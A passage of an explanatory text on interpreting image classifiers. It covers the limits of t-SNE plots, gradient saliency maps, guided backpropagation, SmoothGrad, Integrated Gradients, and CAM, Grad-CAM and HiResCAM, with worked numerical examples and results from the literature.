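The two results differ because they set the widths differently. Li and Mossel's theorem for the sphere holds every width σ fixed, so small differences in distance produce only small differences in probability. Bergam and colleagues let the perplexity set the widths. With a perplexity of 30 and many more than 30 points, the search shrinks the widths until about 30 neighbours stand out, even if they are only marginally closer than the rest. Li and Mossel note this effect in their experiments, where the collapse was much weaker than in the theorem.

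One of these experiments is a good model for a plot of image classes. It used 1,000 points drawn at random from two opposite caps of a sphere in 20 dimensions, with none from the broad band between the caps. t-SNE correctly displayed two clusters. But when the points were coloured by another coordinate, the colours were mixed throughout each cluster, so the arrangement within it preserved almost nothing of the original structure. A plot can therefore separate dogs from boats correctly and still place side by side two dogs that the layer represents quite differently.

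### What the size of a cluster means

The size of a cluster on the plot is a poor measure of how varied its images are. Suppose that photographs of cats lie about 1 unit apart in a layer and photographs of streets about 10 units apart, with the same arrangement otherwise. To reach the same perplexity, t-SNE uses Gaussians ten times as wide for the street photographs. Since 10²/(2(10σ)²) = 1²/(2σ²), the probabilities within the two groups are identical. If the groups are far enough apart not to affect each other's probabilities, nothing in the cost function makes the street cluster larger, so the two clusters can be the same size even though the street photographs are more varied in that layer.

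### Distances between clusters, and outliers

Distances between clusters have little effect on the cost function. With σ = 1, an image at a distance of 10 contributes exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²², to the sum in the neighbour formula, and one at a distance of 20 about 10⁻⁸⁷. Both are practically zero, so if three clusters are this far apart, the algorithm has almost no information about which two are closer, and their positions on the plot depend largely on the random start.

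t-SNE does preserve some large-scale structure when groups are close enough for their members to be neighbours. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted photographs of 20 objects, each taken from 72 angles. Many objects formed closed loops, as expected from the rotation, and four toy cars formed four parallel bands, aligned by the direction each car was facing. But the cars were so similar that t-SNE did not separate them clearly. A gap on the plot is also not always a boundary between classes. In a set of portraits, some people's ten photographs split into two clusters because the person had turned their head or put on glasses.

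Outliers are the clearest example of how a t-SNE plot can lose distance. Bergam and colleagues measured how far an outlier is from the other points by dividing the width of the empty strip between them by the largest distance among the other points or by 1, whichever is larger. This ratio has no upper limit in the original data, but they proved that it can't exceed about 3.27 in a finished t-SNE plot with many points. In their experiments, the ratio in the plot seldom exceeded 0.2. This is because of the minimum share of 1/2n. Even a remote image's probabilities add up to 1, so some of the other images attract it until it lies near them.

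They tested this on 5,050 financial records, of which 50 were fraudulent and lay apart from the rest. t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the ordinary records, while a PCA plot kept most of them separate. They also added 1,100 distant outliers to a set of language-model vectors representing 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. The topic clusters stayed intact and absorbed the outliers, but 220 points placed between groups of articles roughly halved the plot's silhouette score. None of these examples uses a CNN, but the bound holds for any input. A corrupted photograph, or one unlike anything else in the collection, may therefore appear as an ordinary member of a cluster.

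### Checking a plot against the original vectors

The easiest check is to repeat the plot with several random starts and perplexities. A cluster that appears in only one run is probably an accident of the search, and so is the order of clusters if it changes from run to run. The perplexity must stay well below the number of images, n, because at n − 1 or above every neighbour becomes equally likely and the best plot is a single spot. But agreement between runs doesn't show how strong the clusters are, because data with squared distances of 101 and 104 give the same plot as data with squared distances of 1 and 4, at every perplexity and for every start.

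A researcher can check a cluster without relying on the plot by finding each image's nearest neighbours among the full 4,096-number vectors and counting how many belong to the same cluster. This detects images that are neighbours only in the plot. It can't detect exaggerated gaps between clusters, because adding a constant to every distance leaves the order of neighbours unchanged. Detecting those requires comparing the distances themselves, for example with a silhouette score calculated from the original vectors.

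Van der Maaten and Hinton classified 6,000 handwritten digits by giving each one the label of its nearest neighbour. The error was 5.75% with the original 784 pixels and 5.13% with the two t-SNE coordinates, so the plot had kept the information about the classes and made them slightly easier to tell apart. However, this version of t-SNE calculated similarities from all 60,000 digits in the collection, so the plot drew on more data than the pixel comparison did.

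A linear classifier trained on a layer's features can test whether the layer separates particular classes. Its accuracy has to be measured on images it wasn't trained on, because with 4,096 numbers per image it can usually fit any labels, even random ones, perfectly for up to 4,097 images. High accuracy on new images is good evidence that the layer distinguishes the classes, but it doesn't imply a gap between them, since two classes can meet along a flat boundary.

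Another useful check is to run the same classifier on a network with random weights. Donahue and colleagues did this for a collection of object photographs and found that the untrained features performed about as well as traditional hand-designed ones. Some of the structure in a layer can therefore come from the images and the architecture, so only the improvement over the untrained network is evidence of what training added.

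## How does a gradient saliency map rank the pixels of an image?

A gradient saliency map gives every pixel in a photograph a value for one class, to show which parts of the photograph affected that class's score. A t-SNE plot can't show this because it reduces each photograph to a single point. Simonyan and colleagues introduced saliency maps in the same paper as their synthesised class images.

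### From a linear score to a deep network

Suppose a class score were a linear function of the image, S(I) = w·I + b. Raising a pixel by 1 would then change the score by that pixel's fixed weight, so sorting the pixels by the absolute values of their weights would rank them by their effect on the score. If three pixels had weights of 0.5, −2 and 0.1, the second pixel would rank first, because raising it by 1 would lower the score by 2.

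A deep network has no fixed weight for a pixel, because ReLU and max-pooling open different paths for different images. Close to one image I₀, however, a linear function approximates the score well. This is the first-order Taylor expansion:

S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w·(I − I₀), where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

A single backward pass gives the gradient w, which has three numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three as the pixel's saliency. If the gradient of a pixel is 0.2 for red, −0.5 for green and 0.1 for blue, its saliency is 0.5. They averaged the maps from ten crops and reflections of the photograph.

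Taking absolute values discards the sign of each gradient, which shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the class score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) suggests why this gives clearer maps for ImageNet. A dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, although both are evidence for a ball. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, the sign is informative and worth keeping. The paper also recommends capping the values at the 99th percentile, since a few pixels with very large gradients can otherwise make the rest of the map look black.

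### Locating objects without box labels

Simonyan and colleagues entered their maps in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet contest, ILSVRC-2013. For each photograph, a program makes five guesses, each with a class and a box around the object. The photograph counts as an error if no guess has both the right class and a box that fits.

The map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so a box around its brightest pixels could be too small. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the map to start a segmentation by colour:

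1. Take the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as samples of the object, and the 30% with the lowest as samples of the background.
2. Fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the colours of each sample.
3. Run GraphCut, a segmentation algorithm, to assign every pixel to the object or the background.
4. Keep the largest connected piece of the object and draw a box around it.

They did this for each of the network's five highest-scoring classes. The error was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had learned from labelled boxes. Their entry from the previous year, an older kind of system also trained on labelled boxes, had an error of 50.0% on the same data.

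Part of the 46.4% error is not due to the maps, because the network's top five classes missed the correct one in 17.7% of validation photographs. The segmentation also helped produce the correct boxes. If an object's colour stands out from the background, GraphCut can find the whole object from a few well-placed bright pixels. The experiment is good evidence that the largest gradients tend to lie on the object, but much weaker evidence that the network used the whole area inside the box.

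### Sensitivity and contribution

A gradient saliency map ranks pixels by sensitivity, meaning how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. People often misread it as ranking them by contribution, or how much of the score came from each pixel. The two rankings can differ even when the score is linear. For example, if S = 3a + b, with pixel values a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, then a contributes 0.3 to the score of 1.2 and b contributes 0.9. The saliency map still ranks a first, because its gradient is 3 and b's is 1.

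Multiplying each gradient by its pixel value turns sensitivity into contribution, which in this example gives 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. Smilkov and colleagues point out two drawbacks of using this product for photographs. If black has the value 0, black pixels get a contribution of zero, so the map of a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. The product also copies edges from the photograph, which can make the map look sharper even where the gradient has no edge.

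### Three rules for going back through a ReLU

Backpropagation passes a signal back through a ReLU only where the forward input was positive. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, of Zeiler and Fergus uses a different rule: it passes the signal where the signal itself is positive, whatever the forward input was. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, requires both to be positive. For a layer with four ReLUs, the rules give these results:

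| | ReLU A | ReLU B | ReLU C | ReLU D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward input | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal from the layer above | −1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Gradient passes back | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes back | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation passes back | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

ReLU A was active and lowered the score, and only the gradient shows this. ReLU B was inactive, so a small change in its input would have had no effect, but the deconvnet still passes back a 4. Springenberg and colleagues note that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, add that neither can identify negative influences on the output. If a cat in the photograph lowers the dog score, these maps can't show it as evidence against a dog.

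Wang and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, Rectified Gradient, which passes the signal only where the activation multiplied by the signal exceeds a threshold. The products in the table are −2, 0, 15 and 0, so a threshold of 0 reproduces guided backpropagation. A higher threshold removes more weak signals.

Zeiler and Fergus designed the deconvnet to show what in a photograph had caused one activation in a feature map. They used it for the pixel projections that identified the grass detector. It works as follows:

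1. Run the photograph through the network. In every max-pooling square, record the position of the largest entry, which they call a switch.
2. Choose an activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by returning each value to its recorded position and filling the rest of the square with zeros.
4. Apply ReLU, because the feature maps to be reconstructed contain no negative numbers.
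5. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, flipped vertically and horizontally.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer down to the pixels.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that steps 3 and 5 are the same as ordinary backpropagation through pooling and convolution. The deconvnet differs from the gradient only in its ReLU rule.

### Why the modified maps look cleaner

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network had no max-pooling and therefore no switches. For the network's higher layers, the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure, while guided backpropagation produced clear pictures of object parts. They then added max-pooling to the trained network to obtain switches, and guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without them.

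A clear picture of a dog's face may seem to confirm that the network used the face. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, give a different explanation, which is that the modified rules partly reconstruct the photograph. A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) is enough to show how. Suppose that four filters respond to it, and that each has a weight on the dog score and another on the cat score:

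| Filter | Response to the patch | Weight on dog score | Weight on cat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The gradient is the sum of all four filters, each multiplied by its weight. It is (−1, −1) for the dog score and (−1, 1) for the cat score. Guided backpropagation leaves out the filters with negative weights. For both classes, that leaves one filter of each kind, and their sum is (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness.

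With many random filters, the same thing happens on average. Every active filter has a positive response, so it points partly in the direction of the patch, and the remaining parts of the filters cancel. Nie and colleagues proved that, in a network with one convolutional layer of sufficiently many random filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the photograph, whichever class score it starts from. The true gradient in such a network is random noise, which is correct because the network has learned nothing. Reconstruction is easier with small filters. If each filter has 3×3×3 weights, roughly a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

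In the same random network, the deconvnet also produces noise unless the network has max-pooling. Max-pooling mostly selects positive responses, so its switches restore the condition on the forward input that the deconvnet's ReLU rule omits. This is consistent with the failure that Springenberg and colleagues saw in their network without pooling.

The theorem does not cover trained filters, which are far from random. But Nie and colleagues compared the methods on a trained VGG-16, using a photograph of a tabby cat. When they switched to other class scores, the gradient map changed greatly, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. A map that looks the same for every class can't explain why the network preferred one of them. Guided backpropagation also does badly in later tests that randomise a network's weights.

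Zeiler and Fergus found some contrary evidence. When they covered the part of a photograph that appeared in a feature map's projection, the map's activity fell sharply, so the projection did show the region that excited the map. But they studied a single feature map, and a partial copy of that region can be useful even if it reveals nothing about how the network chooses between classes.

### Noise and SmoothGrad

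Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov and colleagues consider two explanations. The network might depend on these pixels, in which case the map is accurate. Or the gradient might fluctuate so sharply between nearly identical images that its value at any one of them means little.

In a test for fluctuations in the gradient, a photograph was changed in small steps into a slightly noisier copy. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image in the sequence correctly, but the gradients for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably.

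A small ripple in the score can dominate the gradient. Suppose the score depends on a pixel's value x as S(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x). The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.01, but it makes the gradient, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), swing between −9 and 11. A saliency map would show the ripple instead of the steady slope of 1.

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image:

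M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ

In the example, the ripple gives the gradient a standard deviation of about 7. Averaging 50 samples reduces this to about 1 and leaves the slope visible. Halving it again would take 200 samples. For Inception V3, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best maps and that using more than 50 samples made little visible difference.

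Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 photographs and judged SmoothGrad's maps to be consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on plain backgrounds. In photographs with two objects, its maps also differed least between the two classes, as expected from the analysis by Nie and colleagues. Smilkov and colleagues made all these comparisons by eye and had no correct answer to check the maps against, so the more coherent maps may not be more accurate.

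SmoothGrad computes the gradient of a smoothed score function, in which each image's score is an average over its noisy neighbours. This gradient is a fair description of the network's behaviour around the photograph, but if the network depends on fine detail, the averaging hides it. The noisy copies may also be images that the network would never receive. For example, adding noise to a white pixel takes it above the maximum brightness about half the time. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to such samples, and puts their share as high as 12.62%.

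### Saturation

A pixel can also matter a great deal and still have a gradient of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x rises from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0. The input has saturated the function. In a classifier, this could happen when a dog's ear is so distinct that making it slightly fainter wouldn't change the score, although removing it would lower the score.

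SmoothGrad doesn't solve this problem. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10% of the range from 0 to 2, a sample would have to fall five standard deviations below x = 2 to reach the sloping part of the function.

Probabilities also saturate. The gradient of a class probability P with respect to that class's score is P(1 − P), which is only about 0.001 when P is 99.9%. Computing the saliency map from the class score instead avoids this source of saturation, but parts of the network before the score can still saturate.

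### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed adding up the gradient along a path instead of reading it at one point. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the image x. For each input number i, the method computes

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The integral is the average gradient along the path. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the change in x gives (2 − 0) × ½ = 1, which is the whole change in f.

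This general property is called completeness. The values assigned to the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline. For a linear score, each pixel gets its weight times its change from the baseline. In the example S = 3a + b, a black baseline gives 0.3 for a and 0.9 for b, which are the contributions that the plain gradient did not show.

Completeness can also be used to check the computation. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points. With five steps in the saturation example, the points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average gradient is 0.4, so the result is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The correct total is 1, so five steps are too few. With 25 steps the result is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the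 correct total.

Two attribution methods can agree on the total and still divide it differently among the inputs. For example, F = min(x₁, x₂) rises by 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight path between them, x₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole change and gives x₂ nothing. The Shapley–Shubik method from economics switches the inputs from baseline to final value one at a time, and averages over both orders. The output rises only when the second input is switched, whichever that is, so each input gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either method is somewhat subjective.

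They argued for the straight path using axioms, or conditions that any such method should meet. Sensitivity requires that if the image and the baseline differ in a single input and have different outputs, that input gets a nonzero value. The plain gradient fails this condition in the saturation example, and guided backpropagation and the deconvnet can fail it too. Implementation invariance requires that any two networks that compute the same function get the same values. They also claimed that, among methods that integrate along a single path, only the straight one always gives interchangeable inputs equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides four new sets of axioms that do single out the method within a class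 of attribution methods. The case for Integrated Gradients therefore depends on accepting one of these sets.

An Integrated Gradients map explains the difference between an image and a baseline, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret the map. In the saturation example, a baseline of 1.5 gives a value of 0, because f is already flat between 1.5 and 2. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero, since xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so the black ball disappears here as well. A white baseline would make white objects disappear. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image or an image of noise. They warn that a low score is not enough, because an adversarial example can score near zero for "elephant" and still contain visible structure that would leave traces in the map.

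### Training networks to have cleaner gradients

Smoothing and integration leave the network unchanged. Another approach is to train a network whose gradients are less noisy. In 2017, Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that SmoothGrad improved them further.

More recent work uses adversarial training, which was developed to protect networks from adversarial examples. At every training step, an algorithm changes each pixel by at most a small amount ε to raise the network's error as much as possible, and the network learns from the altered image. Researchers had observed that networks trained this way have sparser gradient maps, with most of the saliency in few pixels. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation.

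If the score is linear, an attacker who can change every pixel by ε can lower it by at most ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), so adversarial training penalises the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose that pixel 1 is brighter by 1 in photographs of dogs than in other photographs, and pixel 2 by 0.5, and that the dog score has to differ by 1 between the two groups. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both work. The usual penalty on large weights, which adds up their squares, favours (0.8, 0.4), because its sum of squares is 0.8 rather than 1. Adversarial training favours the sparse weights (1, 0), because an attacker can lower the score by only ε with them, compared with 1.2ε with (0.8, 0.4).

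Lunk and colleagues extend this to two-class networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. As the numbers of training images and hidden units grow and ε shrinks at a suitable rate, the best networks approach an optimal classifier that balances a small average sum of absolute gradients against low complexity. The proof uses a training objective that exactly matches adversarial training only for certain loss functions. It doesn't cover deep networks, although Lunk and colleagues' maps for a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet show the same pattern.

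Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, measured the drawbacks of adversarial training. They also tried adding a block near the start of the network that blurs the feature maps, mixes the channels, and adds the result to the unblurred maps. Their results for plain gradient maps include a sparsity index, which is 0 when all pixels have equal saliency and close to 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of it, and an instability index, which measures how much a map changes relative to the change in the class scores.

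| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: accuracy | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10: sparsity | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10: instability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Imagenette: accuracy | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Imagenette: sparsity | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Imagenette: instability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

On CIFAR-10, a set of very small images, the maps became much sparser, but accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points. On the larger photographs of Imagenette, accuracy fell by more than 25 points and the maps became only slightly sparser. Adversarial training made the maps change less when Bhusal and colleagues added noise to the image, and blurring reduced the change further. But adversarial training also made the maps change more for a given change in the class scores, and blurring only partly reversed this.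 The experiments used CNNs and fairly small datasets.

If changing how a network is trained changes the speckle in its saliency maps, as these results suggest, then at least some of the speckle is a real property of ordinary networks. Replacing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one gives a cleaner map, but that map describes a different classifier and can't explain the original's decisions.

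Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without telling them which network each came from. The students rated their trust in the classification at 2.02 out of 5 for ordinary networks and 3.14 for adversarially trained networks with blurring. On the two datasets used for this study, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images, the more trusted networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

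## How does Grad-CAM locate the region behind a class score?

Grad-CAM follows the gradient of a class score back only as far as a late convolutional layer, where positions in the feature maps still correspond to places in the photograph. It weights each map by its effect on the score and adds the weighted maps into one coarse heatmap. Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*.

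### Class activation mapping

CAM requires a network that ends as ResNet does, with averaged feature maps followed by one fully connected layer. Let Aₖ(i, j) be the entry of map k at position (i, j), Z the number of positions, and wₖ the weight from map k to the chosen class. Leaving out the bias, the class score is

S = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j).

Changing the order of the two sums gives

S = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ M(i, j), where M(i, j) = Σₖ wₖAₖ(i, j).

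M, the class activation map, has one number for each position. The class score is the average of those numbers, so the map exactly divides the score among the positions. Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. In a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part, and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

AlexNet and VGG-16 have several fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to rebuild both networks to use CAM. They replaced those layers with a convolutional layer of 1,024 filters, an averaging step and a new classifier, then trained the result on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Top-1 error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet, though adding two more convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%. A CAM heatmap for either network therefore explains the rebuilt version,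 which can differ from the original.

GoogLeNet already ended in the layers the method needs, but its last maps have only 7×7 entries. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers to get 14×14 maps. Top-1 classification error rose from 31.9% to 35.0%, but the heatmaps located objects better. To turn a heatmap into a box, they kept every position above 20% of the maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. On ImageNet's localisation task, the error with five guesses fell from 49.3% to 43.0% on the validation photographs. On the test photographs it was 42.9%, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps and 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on labelled boxes.

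### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made the method work without rebuilding the network. The name stands for gradient-weighted class activation mapping. When no single weight connects a feature map to a class, an average gradient takes its place:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps Aₖ of one convolutional layer, usually the last, after ReLU.
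2. Choose a class and use backpropagation to find the gradient of its score, before softmax, with respect to every entry of those maps.
3. Average the gradients of each map to get one weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j).
4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).
5. Enlarge L to the size of the photograph by interpolation, rescale it so that its maximum is 1, and lay it over the photograph in colour.

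Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Raising every entry of map k by a small amount d changes the class score by about Z·αₖ·d, where αₖ is the map's weight.

Suppose that a layer has two maps of 2×2 entries, with weights of 1 and −1:

```
map 1        map 2        weighted sum     after ReLU
(weight 1)   (weight -1)

4  0         0  0          4   0           4  0
0  0         0  2          0  -2           0  0
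```

The heatmap, enlarged to the size of the photograph, is bright at the top left and dark elsewhere. The bottom right contains evidence against the class, but after ReLU it looks the same as the two empty corners. Selvaraju and colleagues make such evidence visible by reversing the sign of the gradients. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, because removing whatever is in the highlighted region should raise the class score. In the example, the weights become −1 and 1, and only the 2 at the bottom right remains after ReLU.

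For a network that ends as CAM requires, the algorithm gives CAM's own map with the negative values removed. An entry Aₖ(i, j) contributes to its map's average with a factor of 1/Z, and the average contributes to the score with weight wₖ. The gradient is therefore wₖ/Z at every position, and so is its mean αₖ. Substituting this into step 4 gives

L = ReLU(Σₖ (wₖ/Z)Aₖ) = (1/Z) · ReLU(M).

The rescaling in step 5 then removes the constant 1/Z. If the example's weights of 1 and −1 were a CAM network's wₖ, the average gradients would be ¼ and −¼, and the Grad-CAM map would have a 1 where the CAM map has a 4. The proof applies only to the layer directly before the averaging.

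Grad-CAM also works for outputs other than class scores, if they have a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a network that answers questions about photographs. For a question about the colour of a fire hydrant, the heatmap for the answer "red" highlighted the red lower part, and the heatmap for "yellow" highlighted the yellow cap.

### Does the heatmap find the object?

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on ImageNet's localisation task with an unmodified VGG-16, drawing boxes around the region where the heatmap exceeded 15% of its maximum. The task also counts a wrong class as an error, so the last column of the table, calculated from their figures, covers only correctly classified photographs.

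| Method | Top-1 classification error | Top-1 localisation error | Share of correctly classified photographs with a correct box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map, VGG-16 | 30.4% | 61.1% | 56% |
| CAM, rebuilt VGG-16 | 33.4% | 57.2% | 64% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 30.4% | 56.5% | 62% |

Grad-CAM's small advantage over CAM thus comes from the better classifier, not from better heatmaps. Its main benefit is that it doesn't require retraining the network.

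Results on the same task also supported using the ReLU in step 4. With one crop per photograph, leaving it out raised the localisation error from 59.7% to 75.0%. Taking the absolute value of every gradient lowered the error slightly, to 58.2%, although the heatmaps looked worse. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that most ImageNet photographs contain only one class, so the task rarely penalises a heatmap for marking an object of another class.

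They also compared the heatmaps with how the class score changed when patches of the photograph were covered, which is a more direct test of the network's behaviour. Over 2,510 photographs, the rank correlation between the heatmap and the change in score was higher for Grad-CAM (0.254) than for guided backpropagation (0.168), but still weak.

### Guided Grad-CAM and two studies with people

A Grad-CAM heatmap may cover a whole cat without showing whether the stripes or the ears mattered. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by enlarging the heatmap and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. This keeps the map's fine lines only where the heatmap is bright. For "tiger cat", the result shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog beside it. But the lines still come from guided backpropagation, which partly copies the photograph, so sharp stripes are not evidence that the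 network used them.

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether people could tell which class a picture was meant to explain. They chose photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object and made pictures for 90 combinations of photograph and class. They then asked 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which of the two objects each picture showed. The workers were right for 61.2% of the Guided Grad-CAM pictures and 44.4% of the guided backpropagation pictures. Guessing would give 50%, so the heatmap added information about the class, but people still made many mistakes.

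In the second study, Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether pictures help people recognise the better of two networks. VGG-16 was more accurate than AlexNet on the photographs used, with a mean average precision of 79.1 compared with 69.2. The researchers used only photographs that both networks classified correctly, and showed 54 workers one picture from each network. The workers rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to 2, with positive ratings meaning that VGG-16 seemed more reliable. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone.

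Most of the preference for VGG-16 therefore existed without Grad-CAM. The study compared only one pair of networks, so it can't show whether workers recognised better evidence or just preferred VGG-16's pictures. Neither study tested the coarse heatmap alone, which is the form of Grad-CAM that most readers will see.

### A classifier that relied on faces

The most persuasive of the original experiments used heatmaps to find a fault in a classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. The network did well on other images from the search engine but classified only 82% of a separate test set correctly.

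Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a network that was misclassifying several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, which explained the errors. The researchers added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network classified 90% of a more balanced test set correctly, and its heatmaps in their examples covered white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

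The mistakes, the count and the retraining all supported the explanation that the heatmap suggested. A bright face in a heatmap is ambiguous without such checks, and few applications of Grad-CAM include them.

### A coarse grid with an arbitrary brightness

In VGG-16, the heatmap has 14×14 = 196 values, which interpolation spreads over 50,176 pixels. This low resolution affects thin objects most. When Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM to train a network to outline objects, the network missed bicycle frames, and they suggest that the low resolution was the reason.

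Grad-CAM can also use an earlier layer, which has a finer grid, but the heatmaps become worse. Earlier filters respond to edges and textures that occur on many objects, and one weight per map can't separate an edge on the dog from a similar edge on the sofa. In VGG-16 and AlexNet, the last convolutional layer usually gave the clearest heatmaps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope images of tissue, warns that users have to select the layer carefully and that Grad-CAM may highlight background or imaging artefacts.

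A clear, bright heatmap for a class also does not mean that the network considers the class likely, because step 5 gives every heatmap the same maximum. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 was more than 99.99% certain that it showed an airliner. The probabilities for "tiger cat" and "boxer" fell below 10⁻¹⁶, but their heatmaps still marked the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues regard this as robustness.

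The values before rescaling do contain some of this information. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues took a network's five highest-scoring classes for each photograph and rejected any class whose heatmap had a low maximum. A result counted as correct if the heatmap's brightest point lay on an object of that class, or if the rejected class was absent from the photograph. Grad-CAM was correct for 70.6% of results, and an older method, c-MWP, for 60.3%.

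### What averaging the gradients hides

Averaging in step 3 gives a map the same weight everywhere, even if the rest of the network uses different parts of it differently. Suppose that a 2×2 map has a value of 4 at the top left and zeros elsewhere. The gradient is −1 at the top left and 1 at the other three positions:

```
map       gradient     Grad-CAM         gradient × map
                       (mean 0.5)

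4  0      -1  1        2  0             -4  0
0  0       1  1        0  0              0  0
```

The mean gradient is (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, so Grad-CAM gives the top left a value of 0.5 × 4 = +2, marking it as support for the class. The mean is positive only because of the three positions where the map is zero. The gradient at the top left is −1, so if the score is linear in the map, the value of 4 there lowers the score by 4.

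Draelos and Carin (2020) therefore propose, in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, to multiply each entry by its own gradient before adding up the maps:

H(i, j) = Σₖ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j) · Aₖ(i, j)

If a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, the score is a weighted sum of their entries plus a bias, and the gradient of the score with respect to each entry is that entry's weight. The values of H then add up to the score minus the bias. HiResCAM therefore divides the score exactly among positions, as CAM does, but the network doesn't have to average the maps first.

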